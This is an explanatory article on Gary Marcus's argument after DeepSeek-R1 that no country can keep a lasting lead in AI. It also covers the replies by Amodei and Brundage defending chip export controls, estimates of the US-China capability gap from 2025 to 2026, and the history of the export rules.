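# Gary Marcus on DeepSeek-R1 and the end of the race for "AI supremacy"

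## What Marcus argued after DeepSeek-R1

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a long-standing critic of how the AI industry builds its products. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Lovely (2026) calls him AI's most prominent skeptic in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, which argues against him. In January 2025, Marcus published the essay "The race for 'AI Supremacy' is over — at least for now" in his Substack newsletter. He was responding to two models from DeepSeek, a then little-known Chinese company.

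DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write, answer questions and code. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia sells the best-known ones. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose LLM, in December 2024. R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, an LLM trained further, by trial and reward, to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had introduced a model of this type, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek gave its models open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could download the trained parameters and run or modify them. It did all this under US export controls, the Commerce Department rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking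 tools to China.

The news drew more attention because Donald Trump had just returned to office and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the head of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after attending the inauguration, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

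Marcus published his essay on Sunday 26 January, and Nvidia's shares fell steeply the next day. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the losses in US technology stocks at $1 trillion. *Fortune* reprinted the essay that Monday as Marcus (2025), *China just redefined the global AI race*. *The Spectator* also ran it, with a note that Marcus had written it before Nvidia's drop. Marcus answered no to the question in the headline of the magazine's British edition, *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*

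### The argument

Marcus wrote that V3 was nearly state of the art at roughly a fiftieth of the training cost of earlier models (a ratio that depends heavily on what one counts as cost). He called R1 a "competitive (though not fully adequate)" alternative to o1. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, then produced something cheaper still, and a Hong Kong lab made a weaker version of R1 with even less training data. These four results in about a month persuaded him that the US was no longer decisively ahead. Some commenters on his post were less sure. They asked whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, and why someone so suspicious of benchmark scores was taking these at face value. The criticism was fair, since he offered little other evidence that the models were comparable.

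Marcus's argument depends mainly on his claim that labs soon copy each other's new techniques, because everyone who builds LLMs uses much the same methods. As a result, he says, technical leads last "months or even weeks, not years". His best example is R1 itself, which arrived about four months after o1.

Marcus has a further reason for expecting short leads, which goes back to his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he argued that if adding data and compute to LLMs brings diminishing returns, the leaders slow down and the followers catch up. This argument requires progress to slow, which Lovely disputes, but the argument about copying does not. The frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, can improve very fast and still come from several firms at once, provided the followers move as fast as the leader.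 Marcus could therefore be right about short leads even if he is wrong about diminishing returns.

Marcus argued that short leads squeeze profits because they leave companies with "almost no moat left whatsoever". A moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a firm's customers or profits. If a good model no longer requires vast arrays of chips, more firms can build one. Their products become interchangeable and the firms compete mainly on price, which is called commoditization. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already cut prices twice in a few days. OpenAI's revenue was on the order of $5 billion and its outlays were much larger. Marcus repeated his earlier suggestion that the company might become "the WeWork of AI", after the office-rental firm whose valuation collapsed. His argument concerns technical moats. He mentioned a rumour that OpenAI was looking for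 a less technical advantage in its user interface, but he didn't ask whether a brand, a sales force or customer habit might protect profits instead.

Marcus extended his argument about companies to countries. If methods spread within months, no nation can keep a lead in LLMs either. He wrote that this did not mean China had won or even taken the lead. He expected American companies to absorb the Chinese results and produce new ones. He predicted a tie, "with some style points to China" for managing without hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips, and perhaps years in which neither country led decisively.

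Marcus therefore argued against the chip restrictions, which officials in Washington had treated as a delaying tactic that would give the US a few critical years. He said the US had not gained those years, and that Chinese engineers had learned from scarcity to do more with less. He quoted Angela Zhang, who had argued in the *Financial Times* that the US "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. Marcus had expected the restrictions to backfire in a different way. In 2023 he had warned the Biden administration that China would respond by building its own chips, and he conceded that China was far from finishing that work. He also quoted and recommended a defence of the controls by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and agreed that chip supply would still matter.

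Marcus thought a delay worthless partly because reaching GPT-5 first would bring "better boilerplate text writing, but not military genius", a premise that has aged badly. Ma (2026) reported in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* that by June 2026 security researchers were comparing Chinese and American models on their ability to find security bugs, and the Trump administration was limiting access to the most advanced US models. These limits suggest that the government saw the models as more than tools for writing boilerplate. If a few months' lead in finding software flaws is useful to an intelligence service, leads can be short and still have value.

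### Forecasts and bets

Marcus held most of these views before anyone was talking about DeepSeek. On 10 March 2024 he had posted seven forecasts for the end of that year:

- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best
- no massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one)
- price wars
- very little moat for anyone
- no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact
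- modest lasting adoption by companies
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

The essay reprints seven of Marcus's earlier predictions as trends that DeepSeek had accelerated. A few weeks before, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he had judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced but not released. He admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had since valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion. In the same post he expected US and Chinese models to converge during 2025, a forecast that DeepSeek seemed to confirm.

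He also expected chipmakers to keep doing well, writing that shovels would continue to sell throughout the gold rush. Within a month he used the same metaphor to warn that Nvidia might face a world that needed far fewer shovels. DeepSeek's efficiency would be a decent reason to change his mind, but he did not tell readers of the essay that he had done so.

For January 2028, three years on, he offered three bets, "other things being equal":

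- Advances will be more incremental than before, and rivals will quickly match them. GPT-5 or something like it will come, from OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company, and the advantage will be short-lived.
- Models will get cheaper and more efficient, but hallucinations and unreliability will persist.
- Neither country will achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person, by the end of 2027. Racing over LLMs will meanwhile drain resources from more original ideas.

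These predictions are imprecise. Marcus did not specify how many months would count as "quickly" or what error rate would count as "persist". His bet on incremental advances also combines two separate claims, that advances will be small and that competitors will soon match them. Competitors could match even a large advance by the next quarter.

AGI is the exception, because Marcus had bet on something close to it. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Brundage agreed on ten tasks. These range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and include writing legal briefs without invented cases, 10,000 lines of bug-free code and Pulitzer-calibre books. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of the ten at modest cost by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if not, Brundage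 gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Both men accept that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. But Marcus wins if AI fails at three tasks, so it could fall short on prize-worthy books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and learning a new video game within hours, and still transform science or warfare.

### Two weak points in the text

Marcus named the wrong law when he wrote that the CHIPS Act "was designed to slow China in the AI race" and might prove a historic backfire. Congress passed that act in 2022 mainly to subsidise chip factories in the United States. The restrictions on selling chips to China are separate Commerce Department rules. Marcus evidently meant those rules, since he refers to "export controls" in the next paragraph. But the slip makes it less clear what evidence would test his claim, because the success or failure of the factory subsidies would not show whether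 the export rules held China back.

The second problem is harder to attribute to wording. Marcus doubted that getting there first would matter, asked whether the race was a good thing, and warned that in an unregulated one "we might all lose". Yet he closed by advising the US to look beyond LLMs to regain a clear lead, and declared that the country that best fosters "true innovation" would win the race to AGI. These positions are compatible if he thinks the LLM race is pointless and the AGI race is real, but that doesn't explain why a lead in some new kind of AI would last any longer. Marcus (2025) urged investment in more reliable techniques "that are more difficult to copy" in *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, published in *Fortune* on 31 January, but gave no reason to expect that they would be harder to copy. The reasoning in o1 was also a new technique, and it stayed exclusive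 for about four months.

### What he said afterwards

On 28 January, soon after Nvidia's shares fell, Marcus shifted his emphasis. He argued that the biggest threat was to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, because a price war would undercut their hopes of profit, while people would still need Nvidia's chips, "albeit fewer higher end ones". He added that R1 was no smarter than earlier models, only cheaper to train, and that it was still expensive to run. In the *Fortune* version three days later, he still included a warning for Nvidia and said flatly that China had not leapt ahead, because others could easily copy DeepSeek's technique.

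He returned to the theme in the summer of 2026. In a *Financial Times* article that Ma summarises, he compared LLM makers to airlines, which have small margins, intense competition and high expenses, and depend on outside vendors for hardware. At about the same time, he wrote in *China catches up* that the sequence he had been predicting since 2023 "has arrived": no moat, then more competitors, then price wars, then scarce profits. Then on 16 July, according to Froman (2026), the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another open-weight model. In *China has all but caught up*, which TechFeed dates to 21 July, Marcus judged it largely on a par with the best American models. He also listed seven warnings from the January 2025 essay and concluded, "That's basically what has happened."

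| The warning as he restated it in July 2026 | What he wrote in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| The US would win no decisive victory while it focused on LLMs | LLM methods are "too well understood for anyone to get a decisive lead" |
| The two countries would converge on a tie | "we are quickly converging on a tie" |
| Without a technical moat, companies like OpenAI would remain unprofitable | OpenAI's economics "no longer make sense"; it "may well become the WeWork of AI" |
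| Nvidia would be vulnerable | Nvidia "could soon take a serious hit" |
| The CHIPS Act would backfire without doing much to hold China back | "If all this is true", the act "may turn out to be one of the worst backfires in history" |
| Models would get cheaper, but hallucinations would persist | The same, as a bet for January 2028 |
| Racing over LLMs would sap resources from original ideas | The same, attached to the bet against AGI by the end of 2027 |

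Marcus's restatement is mostly faithful to the original, but simpler. He turned his conditional claim about the CHIPS Act into a plain prediction, and still got the name wrong. He reduced the comparison with WeWork to a lack of profit, which makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. He also dropped "soon" from his warning about Nvidia, whose shares did fall the next day but whose sales kept growing. Finally, he left out his concession to Brundage that chips would still matter.

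His treatment of the three bets is odder. He counted the bet on cheap but unreliable models as won eighteen months before its deadline. He repeated the complaint about wasted resources but left out the AGI forecast that came with it, and he omitted the bet on incremental advances entirely. He may have left out the AGI forecast because its deadline had not arrived, but neither had the deadline for the bet he counted as won.

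If the two countries were "quickly converging on a tie" in January 2025, it is strange that the title of the July post describes China as only "all but" caught up a year and a half later. Either the convergence was slow or the US had pulled ahead again in between, and a defender of export controls could use either explanation to argue for them.

### A "CERN for AI"

The rest of the July post is about policy. Marcus wanted Congress to investigate how the US had squandered its lead, including whether Chinese subsidies, espionage or American immigration rules played a part. He then considered seven options. The government could leave OpenAI and Anthropic without help, which he found tolerable, though it might concede much of the market to China. He thought outlawing open-source models would fail because people everywhere already have them. He rejected a bailout. He also rejected a ban on Chinese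 models and regulation that shields American firms from cheaper rivals, because both would raise prices and slow innovation. He was half-serious about buying OpenAI and Anthropic for "two cents on the dollar" and turning them into national laboratories, but worried that the government would use their data for surveillance.

Marcus preferred to stop trying to win and to make AI a global public good. His model was CERN, the European physics laboratory where thousands of scientists from many countries share equipment and publish their findings. He had proposed a "CERN for AI" in *The New York Times* in 2017. He traces the idea to a talk in 2016, while the GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, says it was first presented publicly at a summit there in 2017. In the 2026 version, the US would require every developer to share weights, architectures and training data with accredited scientists,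 and would agree with China to direct AI towards medicine and science. Marcus saw an opportunity in a speech by Xi Jinping in Shanghai on 17 July. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi called for a global effort on AI while objecting to the "overstretching" of national security concerns. Marcus said he did not know whether to take Xi at face value.

This reverses his position from January 2025, when he wanted Congress to investigate Meta's open release of its Llama models because DeepSeek had reportedly started by retraining one of them. The reversal makes sense if he has given up on the race, because the help that open releases give rivals is a problem only for someone trying to stay ahead.

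Chatham House calls a research coalition modeled on CERN an "increasingly prominent proposal", but its supporters want different things from it. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes helping Europe build its own frontier models and catch up with the US and China, which is closer to entering the race than to ending it. Brundage also likes the idea, although he disagrees with Marcus over chips. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments. Marcus's post doesn't include one. Physicists at CERN can give away their results because nobody was going to sell discoveries like the Higgs boson, but the model weights Marcus wants developers to share are AI companies' main asset.

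## The reply that computing power still decides who leads

Two defences of the chip restrictions appeared within days of Marcus's essay, both from people with ties to American AI companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. Three days after Marcus published, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the restrictions more important. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in charge of policy research and AGI preparedness, gave the other defence in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025). The interview came out a day before Marcus's essay, so Brundage was answering someone else's op-ed, which had drawn much the same lesson as Marcus.

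### What V3 and R1 cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 designed for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. That figure excludes salaries, the price of the chips, earlier research, and the trial runs that test designs and data. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the number misleading because it omitted research, but DeepSeek had stated that omission in its report.

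R1's cost became public later in 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. About two-thirds of that went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and reward alone. The total leaves out preparatory work with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated a similar figure, about 2.5 million, using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation needed to train it.

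Marcus's "1/50th" is harder to defend. He didn't name the earlier models he had in mind, and one fifty times as expensive as V3 would have cost about $280 million. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the American models V3 came close to matching, cost "a few $10M's" to train. He gave no exact number, but at an illustrative $30 million, Sonnet would have cost 5.4 times as much as V3. Public figures allow a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for it, on better chips than V3's, for comparable or worse performance.

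The gap shrinks further if one counts all the chips DeepSeek could use. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Starting from the reported 50,000, Amodei guessed that the major US AI companies had two to three times as many.

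| What is compared | American figure as a multiple of DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| Training cost of unnamed "previous models", according to Marcus | about 50 |
| GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B | 11 |
| Training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if it was $30 million | 5.4 |
| Total chips at a major US AI company, by Amodei's guess | 2 to 3 |

The last row rests on a single source. Amodei took his number from reporting on SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel heads, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* had printed it in November 2024 as Patel's "best guess". How DeepSeek got its chips is also disputed. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained "large volumes" of H100s despite the ban, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But even if the true total was half of Patel's estimate,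 the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were less than a tenth of what DeepSeek could use. The cost of the final run is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to produce a V3.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei mainly argues that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. He starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware make each level of performance cheaper, so if efficiency doubles, the 40% model costs $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements were cutting the cost of a given quality to about a quarter each year.

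By this argument, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so a model of its quality would have cost half as much even with the old methods. Together, the two factors make a cost eight times lower "on trend". If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicts $3.75 million for V3. That is less than DeepSeek reported, so Amodei called V3 on trend at best.

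He was a little hard on DeepSeek here. By his own dates, Sonnet was only seven to ten months older than V3. If costs fell fourfold each year, they would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period, putting V3's expected cost between $4.7 million and $6.7 million. The reported $5.6 million is near the middle of that range.

The factor of two is the weakest number in the calculation. Amodei introduced it with "let's say" and said he thought it was generous to DeepSeek, but in DeepSeek's own tests V3 performed about as well as Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it cost about half what the trend predicts, which puts DeepSeek roughly six months ahead of schedule. That would be impressive engineering, but far short of cutting the cost to a fiftieth. Amodei did think it was new that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

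He also denied that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, and called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He expected companies to spend the same money or more on a smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much more. People expect companies to keep the savings, he argued, because they think of AI as a product of fixed quality. This part of the argument works only if the next model is worth its price, which Marcus doubts. If returns to scale are diminishing, as Marcus believes, companies have less reason to reinvest what they save.

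### The crossover point

Marcus's best evidence that leads are short was how quickly R1 followed o1, but Amodei explained that speed differently. He argued that the trial-and-reward stage of training was so new in early 2025 that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a good ordinary LLM to start from could afford that. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models, and expected it to pass quickly as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

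DeepSeek's later figures support Amodei's guess that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", since it took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek was withholding the number because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. But like Amodei, they expected rivals to take longer to match each other as the method scaled up. Brundage compared the first reasoning models to GPT-2, OpenAI's unreliable 2019 model. He doubted that DeepSeek could jump straight from o1's level to o3's, as OpenAI had done with its much larger fleet of chips.

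On this account, DeepSeek developed R1 quickly because a new technique takes little computing power at first, and the gap should widen later. One example can't settle whether that is right. Marcus could point out that labs keep finding new techniques, and that each may also take little computing power at first.

### Would anyone choose fewer chips?

If having fewer chips is better, Brundage asked, why not take away the American companies' chips? He argued that a lab that has learned to get more out of each chip would do even better with more chips.

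DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to agree. Asked about raising capital in July 2024, months before V3, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In the same interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. But he also said that "more investments do not equal more innovation", which fits Marcus's argument. Kevin Xu, a technology investor interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, predicted that DeepSeek would seek Nvidia chips immediately if Washington loosened its export rules.

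Brundage's second argument is that using models also takes computing power. Schneider had asked him about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If distillation lets followers copy a leader cheaply, the leader's chips might not matter. Brundage imagined an extreme case in which everyone has the best possible model in its smallest possible form. A country would still want to run many copies at once, for cyber capabilities, homework and cancer research, and to generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at each hard problem. He compared this to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute.

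This reply is a serious problem for Marcus because it holds even if everything he says about copying is true. Two countries could have equally good models and still get very different amounts of work out of them. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) similarly note in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* that building one impressive model takes far less computing power than serving billions of people.

Brundage's third point was that a policy can be imperfect without being counterproductive. DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had not stopped Chinese progress. They backfired only if China was further ahead than it would have been with all the chips it wanted, and efficient engineering alone doesn't establish that.

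### Where the defenders disagree

Brundage conceded that the export controls had pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, and Sheehan thought so too. Amodei disagreed. He wrote that the controls were "not the main factor", that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained in resources than American companies, and that its engineers were simply very good.

Amodei's view that DeepSeek was barely short of chips is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint about chip bans, and it raises the question of what the controls had achieved by then. Amodei said the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He also took the reported mix of chips as a sign that loopholes were closing. DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s before the US banned them in October 2023, the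 weaker H20s were still legal, and without the controls, he argued, it would have had a full fleet of H100s. Winter-Levy added that the controls had only begun to work in late 2023, and that American companies were just starting to install a newer generation of chips that China could not legally buy.

Brundage concedes that scarcity spurred innovation, which supports part of Marcus's argument. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei expected American labs to adopt any they had not already discovered. American labs would then gain the same efficiency without China's shortage of computing power.

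Marcus granted that chips would still matter but objected that Brundage "undersells software advances and oversells hardware quantity". He did not estimate how much either was worth, and the objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If labs copy each other's methods within months, better software cannot give anyone a lasting lead, and the remaining difference is in hardware, which is much harder to copy. Marcus can avoid this conclusion by arguing that extra computing power no longer improves models much. His case against the controls would then depend on diminishing returns, though his case for short leads would not.

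### What each side expected of 2026

Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries advancing very rapidly in science and technology, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China did not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

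In a comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that China could steal the first such models. Another suggested that China might still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete, which is also Brundage's second argument.

Brundage gave no dates, but he expected both countries' AI to look quite different within a year and American companies to benefit from their larger supply of chips. Marcus had bet that the two countries would quickly match each other and that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

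The two sides therefore disagree about how the gap in capability between the best Chinese and American models should have changed by 2026. If Amodei is right about the crossover point, the gap should have widened as reasoning models became more expensive to train, provided the controls held. Marcus's view implies that Chinese labs would stay within months of the leaders however much the Americans spent. If the gap failed to widen, Amodei could blame poor enforcement of the controls. Marcus's view is also hard to refute, because he is vague about timing. He would see a steady lag of six months as a tie, while Amodei might consider it decisive if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

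## How far China trails, and whether export controls backfired

Marcus and his critics both cite the capability gap between the best Chinese and American models. The most detailed public measurements of that gap come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The department also writes the export controls, so CAISI has a stake in the results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI publishes its scores for each test, and its later results were less favorable to the US.

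### What the testers found

In that first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The American lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model to date, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 93% on one mathematics test, against 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 56%, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4, both of which were already months old.

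CAISI (2026) gave the first estimate of the lag in months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school testing, which assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task with difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plotted each model's ability against its release date. The lag is the horizontal distance between the Chinese and American trend lines.

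V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

The next Chinese models came closer. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in cybersecurity with a four-month-old model. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own tests, with GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

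The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a narrower official test of the model that led Marcus to say China had all but caught up. It covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. The testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. These results put it well short of parity in hacking but don't show how it compares in other fields. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model as a whole to be at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

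By September the gap in hacking had shrunk again. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do this five months earlier, which is why Anthropic restricted access to it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarm about open-weight rivals, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

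| Chinese model | Date | Nearest American match | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks | No estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 overall; Opus 4.6 in cyber | 6 months overall; 4 in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best models in cyber | No official estimate |
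| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, according to Anthropic | 4 to 5 months, in cyber only |

An eight-month lag in spring 2026, twice R1's lag behind o1, is roughly what Amodei predicted, but he did not predict that the gap would then narrow. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single series. Still, they suggest that Marcus was too early when he described a tie in January 2025, and that the lead he dismissed was shrinking by mid-2026.

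### Why other estimates are smaller

Many published estimates put China much closer to the US than CAISI does. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) collects several of them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang Yaqin, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University, estimated a lag of two to three months. China Daily is a state newspaper, but American sources give similar figures. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, gives the same estimate as Zhang, down from 12 to 14 months. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allows for a gap of three to twelve months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

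Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about two months behind, because DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which the model did well. CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests that the public can't see, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 2 percentage points on three mathematics contests, but by 35 on three harder tests that DeepSeek had not reported, which covered hacking, abstract puzzles and translating programs between computer languages.

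The mathematics scores also show why a gap of 3% can coexist with a lag of eight months. Once every good model scores above 95%, they can't differ by much. Percentages are also hard to compare with each other. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, while Stanford put it at 2.7% for March. Lags in months are hard to compare too. If AI is improving faster, a six-month lag in 2026 is a bigger difference in ability than one in 2024, a point Mowshowitz makes about Kimi K3.

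Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made, because a lab's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". He wrote this within days of new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

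Finally, the best American models are not always publicly available. CAISI's eight-month estimate compares only publicly released models. Two months later, CAISI tested Mythos Preview while it was still restricted. It scored 57% at building attacks on Chrome's engine, compared with 41% for the best public American model in the comparison and 21% for GLM-5.2. The public gap is the relevant one for customers choosing a product, but restricted models also count toward the military advantage that worries Washington, so the public estimates may understate the American lead there.

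### What the rules were

The export controls that Marcus judged in January 2025 changed repeatedly over the next two years, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both tightened and relaxed them.

- **October 2022.** BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- **November 2023.** Tighter rules took effect on 17 November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists additional chipmaking equipment among the changes. BIS also began to require licences for chips going to Chinese-owned firms outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
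- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. It took effect on 13 January, with compliance generally due on 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).
- **April to July 2025.** Nvidia disclosed in April that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for that market. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to license the H20 after all.
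- **January 2026.** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Baker McKenzie names Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, among those eligible.
- **May 2026.** BIS issued guidance on 31 May that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed licences.
- **November 2026.** A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November.

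The last rule addressed a four-year-old gap. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 760 H100s, or little more than a third of the computing power of the cluster that trained V3.

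The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule's full effects could not have appeared by December 2026.

### Three meanings of "backfired"

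People who say the controls backfired may mean that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient, that it sped up China's own chipmaking, or that Chinese models kept improving anyway. Each claim needs different evidence, and as Brundage pointed out, controls can fail to slow a rival without helping it.

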